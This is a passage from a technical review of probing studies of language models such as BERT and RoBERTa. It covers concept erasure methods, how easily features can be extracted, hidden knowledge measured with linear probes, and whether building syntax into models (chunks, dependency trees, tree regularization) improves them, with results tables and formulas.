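where uᵢ is the average vector of the words with that label and uᵣ is the average of all the others, and it deletes these directions once. LEACE is slower but comes with a proof that it removes all linear information about the property. Both delete one direction per label, so 45 for the detailed parts of speech, where INLP needed 765 in the repeated experiment.

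Each cell in the table gives two accuracies for BERT at predicting visible words, the first after deleting the property and the second after deleting the same number of random directions instead.

| Method | Grammatical relation (%) | Part of speech, 45 types (%) | Part of speech, 12 types (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 7.1 / 12.3 | 12.3 / 56.5 | 61.9 / 89.7 |
| INLP, repeated | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
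| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

The original finding for the 45 parts of speech did not reproduce with INLP, because random deletion now lowered accuracy more than deleting the property did. It did reproduce with mean projection and LEACE, but they lowered accuracy by only 29 and 23 points, compared with 82 in the original study. Random deletion of the same size had almost no effect. Restoring the true labels after mean projection brought accuracy to about 96.8% for all three properties, but after INLP, accuracy for grammatical relations reached only 87.1%.

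This prevents most of the unintended damage but doesn't solve the problem of correlated features. The difference between two averages includes every feature on which the two groups of words differ. Determiners are short and very common, so deleting the direction that marks them may also delete information about how common a word is. The test with the true labels can't rule this out because, as Elazar and colleagues concede, the labels may let the model make up for other losses.

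The evidence is also limited to one run per result on a single model. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not obtain the phrase-boundary data, so they did not retest the clearest case of a property that a probe finds but BERT does not use. Older practice also persists. They counted 125 papers since 2024 that cited INLP without mentioning either newer method.

### What fine-tuning builds on

Many design decisions concern a model that will be trained further, and that training may build on different information from what the frozen model uses. In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) replaced some of BERT's 12 layers with random weights, fine-tuned the whole model and measured how much accuracy it lost. They used three GLUE tasks (classifying film reviews, judging whether English sentences are acceptable, and matching answers to questions)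 and also probed each layer of the intact model on the same tasks.

Probes on the first six layers scored near chance on all three tasks. Yet keeping only those layers and randomising the rest gave much better results after fine-tuning than randomising every layer. Fine-tuning starts from a layer's weights, which can be useful even if the layer's output doesn't yet contain the answer. When its layers were shuffled before fine-tuning, BERT did little better than a network with random weights, so the layers depend on one another in a way that probing them one at a time can't measure.

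Accuracy followed the probing scores much more closely when the model was fine-tuned on 500 examples than on 5,000 or 50,000. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that probing is like fine-tuning with no data, since it leaves the model unchanged, and that more data lets training change more of the original model. That may also be why probing a trained speech recogniser did not reliably identify the best layer for a phone loss.

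Probing did better at predicting behaviour in a study that measured how easily a classifier learns a feature. Inference models often decide that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences share all their words. Yet probes can recover who did what from BERT's vectors with over 90% accuracy. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked why a model would rely on a weaker clue, such as word overlap, when it also has a better one. They hypothesised that the choice depends on how easy each feature is to extract and how much evidence the training data contain against the weaker one.

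They measured ease by minimum description length, the number of bits needed to send someone the correct labels if both sides have the model's representations. The sender transmits the labels in successively longer blocks, and after each block both sides train a classifier on everything sent so far. The cost is

MDL = Σᵢ −log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

plus the cost of the first block, where pᵢ is the probability that the classifier trained on the first i blocks gives to the next labels. If a feature is easy to extract, the classifier learns it from a few examples and the remaining labels cost almost nothing.

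In an artificial test, Lovering and colleagues trained a small network to classify sequences of ten numbers. The presence of the number 2 was an unreliable clue that usually accompanied the feature that determined the label. They varied the share of training examples in which the clue appeared without that feature. When the feature was the presence of the number 1, which is as easy to extract as the clue, one such counterexample in a thousand was enough for the network to make no errors. When the feature was that the first and last numbers matched, the network kept relying on the clue even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data. The matching feature took about 398,000 bits to transmit, compared with 290 for the presence of a 1.

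Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned language models, including BERT, T5 and GPT-2, on 20 sets of generated English sentences and found statistically significant correlations of the same kind. They note that they have not shown the relationship to be causal. Their classifiers were not probes in the usual sense, because training could change all the parameters of the underlying model. The measure is closer to a short fine-tuning run, so it's less surprising that it predicts the outcome of a longer one. The fine-tuning sets were also small, at about 2,000 examples.

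*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same preference for more extractable features when the training signal is a reward. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) notes that the measure doesn't transfer easily to in-context learning. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses description length to predict which features a network will rely on at a given amount of training data, and confirms the predictions on partly artificial datasets.

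This is consistent with the deletion experiments, because a property can be easy to extract but useless for predicting words, as phrase boundaries seem to be when BERT can see the word. But if two features both predict the right answer, a fine-tuned model tends to use the one that is easier to extract. A designer could use this to estimate how many counterexamples a training set needs, which is more specific guidance than most probing results provide.

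### Information that a model holds but does not express

A model may also hold information that would improve its answers and fail to use it when it writes. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this hidden knowledge and propose a way to measure it. For each question they collect correct and incorrect answers, score every answer and compute

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

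They calculate K with external and internal scoring methods. External methods use only the probabilities the model gives to words, such as the probability of writing the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal method is a linear probe on the model's vectors for the question and answer. The model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a clearly higher K than every external method.

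One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the B58 name with a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them put "BMW" far ahead and ordered three pairs correctly. Ranking them by its probability of replying "True" ordered five correctly, and ranking them by the probe's score ordered all eight correctly.

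Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had another language model grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best external method. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

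The probe may have learned something from its own training, such as which kinds of name tend to be right. Gekhman and colleagues limit this risk by training the probe on other questions and by comparing answers to the same question, so that a general sense of when the model is unsure doesn't help. Part of the gap can also be closed easily without a probe. In every setting, asking the models whether each answer was true gave a better ranking than using their probability of writing it.

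If a model lacks a fact, engineers can add text that contains it or let the model look it up. If the model's vectors already separate the right answer from the wrong ones, more text about the fact may help little, and engineers have to change how the model gets from its vectors to its words. One option is to sample many answers and use the probe to pick one. This raised average accuracy to 23.7%, from 21.2% when the model wrote its most likely words.

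The gain was small because the correct answer was often not among the 1,000 samples. When the researchers added it by hand, the probe's choices were right 32.0% of the time. Most of the possible improvement therefore depends on getting the model to include the right answer among its samples, which a probe that only ranks answers can't do. Changes to the training text may also help bring out stored facts, as rewording did for the invented biographies.

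A probe can help engineers tell whether a model lacks knowledge or fails to express it. In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of the questions, about a sixth of these failures, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it. In the rest, the model more likely lacks the knowledge, although a linear probe can overlook information stored in a more complicated form. Gekhman and colleagues don't know why the gap is four times as large in Gemma as in Llama, so engineers would have to measure their own model before choosing a remedy.

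## Whether adding the structure that probes look for improves a model

The second disagreement is about what happens when engineers build the structure that probes look for into a model. Most often that structure has been syntax, the way words combine into phrases and sentences. In "he is very happy now", the phrase "very happy" is part of a larger phrase, "is very happy". Linguists draw these groupings as a tree. They also use dependency trees, which link each word to the word it grammatically depends on. By 2019, probes had recovered a good deal of syntax from ELMo and BERT. That could mean that syntax matters and adding more would help, or that the models already have enough.

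### Phrases for ELMo

In *Shallow Syntax in Deep Water*, Swayamdipta, Peters and colleagues (2019) tried two ways of using syntax with a transformer version of ELMo. Both used chunks, short phrases that don't overlap, because a program can mark them quickly and with an F1 score of about 97%. In the first, they pretrained the model on a billion words and gave it the position and type of the last completed chunk along with the preceding words. In the second, they left ELMo unchanged and gave chunk labels to the network that used its vectors for a task.

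The table gives F1 for finding names and for parsing (recovering a sentence's full tree), and accuracy for judging how positive a film review is.

| Model | Names | Parsing | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ELMo | 88.1 | 88.9 | 51.6 |
| No ELMo, chunk labels added | 88.6 | 90.8 | 51.1 |
| ELMo | 91.5 | 94.1 | 53.0 |
| ELMo, chunk labels added | 91.6 | 94.3 | 52.6 |
| ELMo pretrained with chunks | 91.5 | 94.1 | 53.0 |

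Chunk labels improved parsing by 1.9 points without ELMo but by only 0.2 points with it. Swayamdipta and colleagues conclude that ELMo's pretraining makes additional shallow syntax largely redundant.

They also probed the model they had pretrained with chunks. A probe for chunks scored 96.9 on it, compared with 92.2 on ordinary ELMo, so the new training put more chunk information into the vectors. The model did slightly worse on seven of the nine other probes. The chunk probe alone would have made the change look like a success, although no task improved noticeably.

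### Dependency trees for BERT

Chunks leave out most of a sentence's structure, so full trees might have done better. In *Do Syntax Trees Help Pre-trained Transformers Extract Information?*, Sachan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) gave BERT full dependency trees through a graph neural network, in which each word draws information only from the words linked to it in the tree. The network sat on top of BERT in one design, called late fusion, and fed its output into the attention of every BERT layer in the other, called joint fusion.

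Their main task was semantic role labelling, working out who did what to whom. They tried trees from three sources and averaged each result over five runs. A parser's accuracy here is the share of words it links to the right word.

| Source of the trees | Parser accuracy (%) | Late fusion (F1) | Joint fusion (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trees, BERT alone | – | 87.48 | 87.48 |
| General-purpose parser | 84.20 | 87.45 | 87.36 |
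| Parser trained on the same kind of text | 92.66 | 87.39 | 87.52 |
| Human annotators | – | 90.12 | 90.97 |

Human-made trees improved the score by up to 3.5 points, and with late fusion they improved even the larger models BERT-large and RoBERTa-large by about two points. Trees from a parser gave no real gain, even when the parser was right about more than 90% of words. A deployed system can't get the gain from human-made trees, because nobody can supply them for each new sentence.

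The result suggests that BERT had learned about as much syntax as an automatic parser could supply, but not all the syntax that would help. But the gap may be smaller than 3.5 points, because the annotators who labelled semantic roles in this data worked from the same hand-made trees, so the trees partly reveal where each role begins and ends.

On two other tasks, the trees helped even less. Human-made trees did not improve the recognition of names. For identifying the relation between two people or organisations, late fusion with parser output raised the score by 0.3 points, and joint fusion lowered it by about 4.5. Trees also did not reduce the drop in scores on unfamiliar kinds of text, where syntax might be expected to help because grammar changes less than vocabulary. When Sachan and colleagues trained on newspaper articles and tested on other genres, scores fell by 6.9% with or without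 trees.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2021) found more benefit in *Syntax-BERT*. They built syntax trees into BERT, RoBERTa and T5 and report consistent improvements on a range of language-understanding datasets. Their method and tasks were different, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that any gain from automatically generated trees depends heavily on the details of the method and task.

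### A teacher that knows grammar

Another option is to use syntax only while pretraining the model, so that the finished model needs no parser. Kuncoro, Kong and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Structure Distillation Pretraining For Bidirectional Encoders*, did this by having BERT imitate a recurrent neural network grammar, a model that generates a sentence together with its syntax tree and merges each finished phrase into a single vector. This teacher model is good at grammar but slow. They could train it on only 3.6 million sentences, about 3% of BERT's training text, and that took three weeks on a graphics processor.

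When BERT has to fill the gap in "The dogs by the window ___ the cat", a teacher that reads from left to right will favour plural verbs, which is right, but "bark" will look as good to it as "chase" because it hasn't seen "the cat". Kuncoro and colleagues therefore trained a second teacher to read from right to left and combined the two:

P(w) ∝ t(w | words before) · r(w | words after) / q(w)

Here t and r are the probabilities that the two teachers give to the word w, and q is how common w is overall. Both teachers already favour common words, so the division avoids counting that preference twice. During pretraining, half of BERT's loss came from imitating P and half from predicting the actual hidden word.

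The table compares ordinary BERT with the best of the versions trained this way. "Coreference" means finding which expressions refer to the same thing.

| Test | Ordinary BERT | BERT with syntactic teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for detailed grammatical categories | 93.88 | 95.2 |
| Parsing | 95.35 | 95.70 |
| Semantic role labelling | 86.08 | 86.39 |
| Coreference | 72.71 | 73.69 |
| GLUE: is the sentence acceptable English? | 53.1 | 55.3 |
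| GLUE: average of seven other tasks | 84.2 | 83.5 |

The trees seem to have caused the gains, because training BERT to imitate a teacher of similar size without trees mostly made it worse. But the gains were largest on the probe, where errors fell by about 22%, compared with 3.6% for coreference and 2.2% for semantic roles. BERT did slightly worse on the seven GLUE tasks that depend less on grammar. Kuncoro and colleagues suggest that the teacher represented meaning less well because it was trained on much less text, and that it passed this weakness on to BERT.

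The method helped more when there was little data for fine-tuning. With 5% of the usual examples, it cut parsing errors by 16%, compared with 7.6% with the full set. For semantic roles, the reductions were 3.5% and 2.2%.

### What models learn from a little text

These results fit the explanation that a model has already learned any property a probe finds easily, so adding that property supplies little that the model lacks. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence for this. It measures how each ability grew with the amount of text by comparing versions of RoBERTa trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words with the standard version, which was trained on about 30 billion.

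Probes for syntax made 90% of their total improvement by about 10 million words, roughly the low end of what a child hears while learning to speak. Probes for aspects of meaning, such as who did what to whom, were still improving slightly after 100 million words. A commonsense probe, which had to use knowledge of the world to work out what a pronoun referred to, improved substantially only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. Scores on SuperGLUE, a set of harder language-understanding tasks, grew fastest above 1 billion words and mostly showed no sign of levelling off at 30 billion.

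Zhang and colleagues therefore think that most of the recent improvement in large models comes from knowledge other than the linguistic features that probes usually target. So building syntax into a model should bring only small gains, because a model learns most syntax from a tiny fraction of the usual training text.

The evidence has some weak points. Each score is relative to the best model in the study, so "90% of the improvement" doesn't mean 90% of a perfect score. The commonsense result comes from one small, noisy dataset. An earlier study with T5 found instead that 500 million words could be enough for similar downstream performance, and Zhang and colleagues think the number of training steps may partly explain the difference.

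Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation for the delay, which leaves more room for syntactic training to help. A model may encode a grammatical feature early but learn to rely on it only much later. Warstadt and others found that RoBERTa needed orders of magnitude more text to prefer linguistic features over superficial ones than to encode the linguistic ones. *How to Plant Trees in Language Models* (2023) similarly reports that RoBERTa developed a robust tendency to generalise by grammatical structure only with far more text than a person is likely to encounter. If this explanation is right, the useful change would be to get a model to use the syntactic information it already has rather than to add more.

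### Where models still fall short

Researchers may also have been adding the wrong part of grammar. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles reporting 1,015 results on syntax in transformer language models. Most of the work is on part of speech, agreement and sentence trees, which existing tools label easily. Much less of it covers phenomena where grammar and meaning interact, such as which noun "herself" can refer to.

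Graichen and colleagues compared models by their scores on BLiMP, a test made of pairs of nearly identical sentences. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, and the model should give it a higher probability. Random guessing scores 50%, and the average over models was 72%. Models typically scored above 85% on agreement but below 75% on phenomena such as what "herself" refers to and the use of "any" and "ever". The best model matched or beat people in 7 of the 11 categories where the review compares them.

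So models do best on the grammar that researchers have studied most, and chunks and trees mainly provide information about that grammar. The properties that models lack are harder to label, which makes them harder to probe for and train on. This evidence comes from a single English benchmark, and many of the models were small.

Probing has also become less common in this field. The review counts 24 probing studies of models like BERT in 2022 and 9 in 2023, and Graichen and colleagues suggest the drop may reflect growing awareness of the method's limits. In the title of a 2025 paper they cite, Agarwal and colleagues write that probing for syntax "fails to explain performance on targeted syntactic evaluations". This is a problem for anyone using a syntax probe to decide what a model needs.

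### A loss that rewards tree-like computation

The strongest positive result comes from asking whether a model computes in a tree-like way, building the meaning of each phrase from its parts before combining it with the rest of the sentence. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022) asked this in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, whereas a probe tests whether a tree can be recovered from the model's vectors.

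In a strictly tree-like computation, the vector for "very happy" would be the same regardless of the surrounding words. Murty and colleagues therefore took every possible stretch of words in a sentence and compared its usual vector with the one the model produced when they blocked attention to the words outside it. They then found the tree whose phrase vectors changed least. The method requires no trained classifier or labelled trees.

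They applied it to small transformers at intervals during training on three artificial or specialised tasks, such as turning sentences into logical formulas. Seven of eight encoders became more tree-like. On two of the three tasks, the more tree-like encoders also tended to do better on new combinations of familiar words. A supervised probe missed most of the gradual change because its score levelled off early in training. On one task, it also recovered worse trees than the method without labels.

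Nandi, Manning and Murty (2025), in *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization*, turned this measurement into an auxiliary loss. It acts on a few attention heads in one layer of a decoder-only model, so the vector h_j that these heads produce at word j depends only on the words up to j. For a stretch of words from i to j, the independence score is

SCIN(i, j) = ‖orth(h_j, h_(i−1))‖ + ‖orth(h_(j+1), h_j)‖

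orth(x, y) = x − (x · y) y

When x and y have length 1, the length of orth(x, y) is the sine of the angle between them, which is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The score is high when the vector at the end of the stretch is nearly at right angles to the vectors just before and just after the stretch.

Suppose that a parser divides the phrase from i to j after word p. Each possible division q gets the score

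s(i, q, j) = SCIN(i, q) + SCIN(q + 1, j)

and the loss for the phrase is

loss(i, j) = log Σ_q exp s(i, q, j) − s(i, p, j)

The phrase "is very happy" can be divided as "is | very happy" or "is very | happy", and the parser chooses the first. If both divisions have the same score, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the correct division scores 2 points higher, the loss falls to about 0.13. Training sums this loss over all the phrases in the parser's tree and adds the total to the ordinary language-modelling loss. The model's architecture doesn't change, and the finished model needs no parser when it runs.

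### Where the tree loss helps

Nandi and colleagues first tried the loss on two small artificial tasks that require grammar. In the first, turning statements into questions, ordinary four-layer models averaged 42.1% on new sentences after 500,000 training steps, and models trained with the tree loss averaged 99.6%. In the second, changing the tense of a verb, the average rose from 47.2% to 90.4%.

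They then pretrained models on ordinary text from BLLIP, a collection of newspaper articles with ready-made parses, and WikiText, taken from Wikipedia. They tested the models on SyntaxGym, another set of grammar tests, which measures how much probability a model gives particular words. They also measured perplexity, for which lower is better, on text like the training text and on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed sentences.

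| Training text | Model | BLiMP (%) | SyntaxGym (%) | Perplexity, similar text | Perplexity, Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLLIP | Ordinary | 72.2 | 71.9 | 21.6 | 49.1 |
| BLLIP | Tree loss | 74.8 | 80.0 | 22.3 | 44.6 |
| WikiText | Ordinary | 71.0 | 69.4 | 17.5 | 331.5 |
| WikiText | Tree loss | 72.5 | 73.7 | 17.8 | 411.1 |
| WikiText, some BLLIP | Ordinary | 71.5 | 67.2 | 18.3 | 53.2 |
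| WikiText, some BLLIP | Tree loss | 74.1 | 76.7 | 19.7 | 50.8 |

In all three settings, the tree loss improved both grammar scores but slightly worsened the prediction of text like the training text. On the Penn Treebank, it lowered perplexity only when the model also learned to predict BLLIP text. When the models trained on BLLIP only through the tree loss, perplexity rose by 24%. Nandi and colleagues think the loss then acted on vectors that the model had not yet learned to compute properly for that kind of text. The Penn Treebank is a mild test of unfamiliar text for a model trained on BLLIP, since both draw on the *Wall Street Journal*.

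A model trained with the tree loss on half of BLLIP scored 4.4 points higher on SyntaxGym than an ordinary model trained on all of it. The extra loss lengthened training by about 25%, not counting the time to parse the text, so the model trained on half the data still reached its higher score in less time.

At this scale, the explanation that the model has already learned the syntax is incomplete. BLLIP has about 42 million words, more than Zhang and colleagues found RoBERTa needed to encode most of the syntax that probes test. Yet a loss that pushed the model to organise its computation by phrase still improved its grammar. The models and tests differ, so the comparison is loose, but it supports the idea that encoding syntax and using it are separate abilities.

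Other methods improve grammar further but change more of the model. Sartran, Barrett and colleagues (2022) built Transformer Grammars, which generate a sentence's tree along with its words and restrict attention to match the tree. In the comparison by Nandi and colleagues, these scored 82.5% on SyntaxGym, against 80.0% for the tree loss, but predicted BLLIP text much worse. Pushdown layers, which keep track of unfinished phrases, did better than the tree loss on both grammar and BLLIP perplexity, but they need a modified architecture and extra computation at run time.

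The gains of models that generate trees might come from the extra computation they perform. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025) tested this by training such models on meaningless trees that always branch left or always branch right. These models predicted text less well than models trained on real trees and did much worse on grammar tests, so correct syntax mattered.

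Tree regularization comes close to what supporters of probing hoped for, because an analysis suggested a specific change and the change worked. But the analysis was not a probe, and when Murty and colleagues compared the two, a probe missed much of what the analysis found. Evidence for larger models is limited. Nandi and colleagues report that further pretraining with the tree loss improved the grammar scores of Sheared Llama, a cut-down version of Llama 2. When they used the loss in fine-tuning for natural language inference, it reduced the drop in accuracy on deliberately misleading examples by up to 41.2 points. This fits the earlier finding that inference models rely on word overlap, since two sentences with the same words can have different subjects, and a tree shows the difference.

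### The argument from scale

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton argued against building human knowledge into AI systems. He wrote that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, such knowledge helped at first but later held systems back, and general methods that could use growing amounts of computing power eventually did better. On this view, adding syntax to a language model is unnecessary because bigger models trained on more text will learn it anyway.

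Adding information from parsers did little to improve BERT, and in the studies that Graichen and colleagues collected, BLiMP scores rise steadily as models learn from more text. But more text doesn't always help. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Hu and others in which a GPT-2 model trained on 42 million words did about as well on a syntax benchmark as a similar model trained on 100 times as much. Kuncoro and colleagues use the same work to argue that a model's built-in assumptions matter more for syntax than the amount of data. The trend in Graichen and colleagues' review may be steeper partly because the models trained on more text were often larger too.

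The gains from the tree loss are consistent with Sutton's view, since he expected built-in knowledge to help in the short run. A fair test would compare a large model trained with the tree loss to one that used the same extra computation to train on more text. It should also measure more than grammar, because the tree loss made ordinary prediction slightly worse in every pretraining comparison above.

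The case for built-in syntax is stronger when text is scarce, as it is for children and for most of the world's languages. But languages with little text often have no accurate parser either. Kuncoro and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method, and it also applies to the tree loss, which needs a parser's trees for at least some of the training text.

### The BabyLM challenge

The BabyLM challenge tests what helps a model learn from little text. Since 2023, its organisers have invited teams to train the best language model they can on a fixed amount of text, and have scored the results on grammar and language understanding. The main tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words, about as much language as a child encounters. If findings about linguistic structure were the key to learning from so little text, entries that used them should have done well.

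According to the organisers' report on the 2023 round, the winning entries used LTG-BERT, an architecture that combines several refinements to the transformer. Other teams did well by using shorter training passages or training a model to imitate other models. Many teams tried curriculum learning, which presents easier text first, but it mostly failed. In 2024, the best entry was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words.

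None of these successful changes builds in a linguistic property that probes had looked for. Teams could find the changes by training models and comparing their scores. After the 2024 round, the organisers reported that performance was strongly related to the amount of computation used in training, so computing power was an advantage even when the amount of text was fixed.
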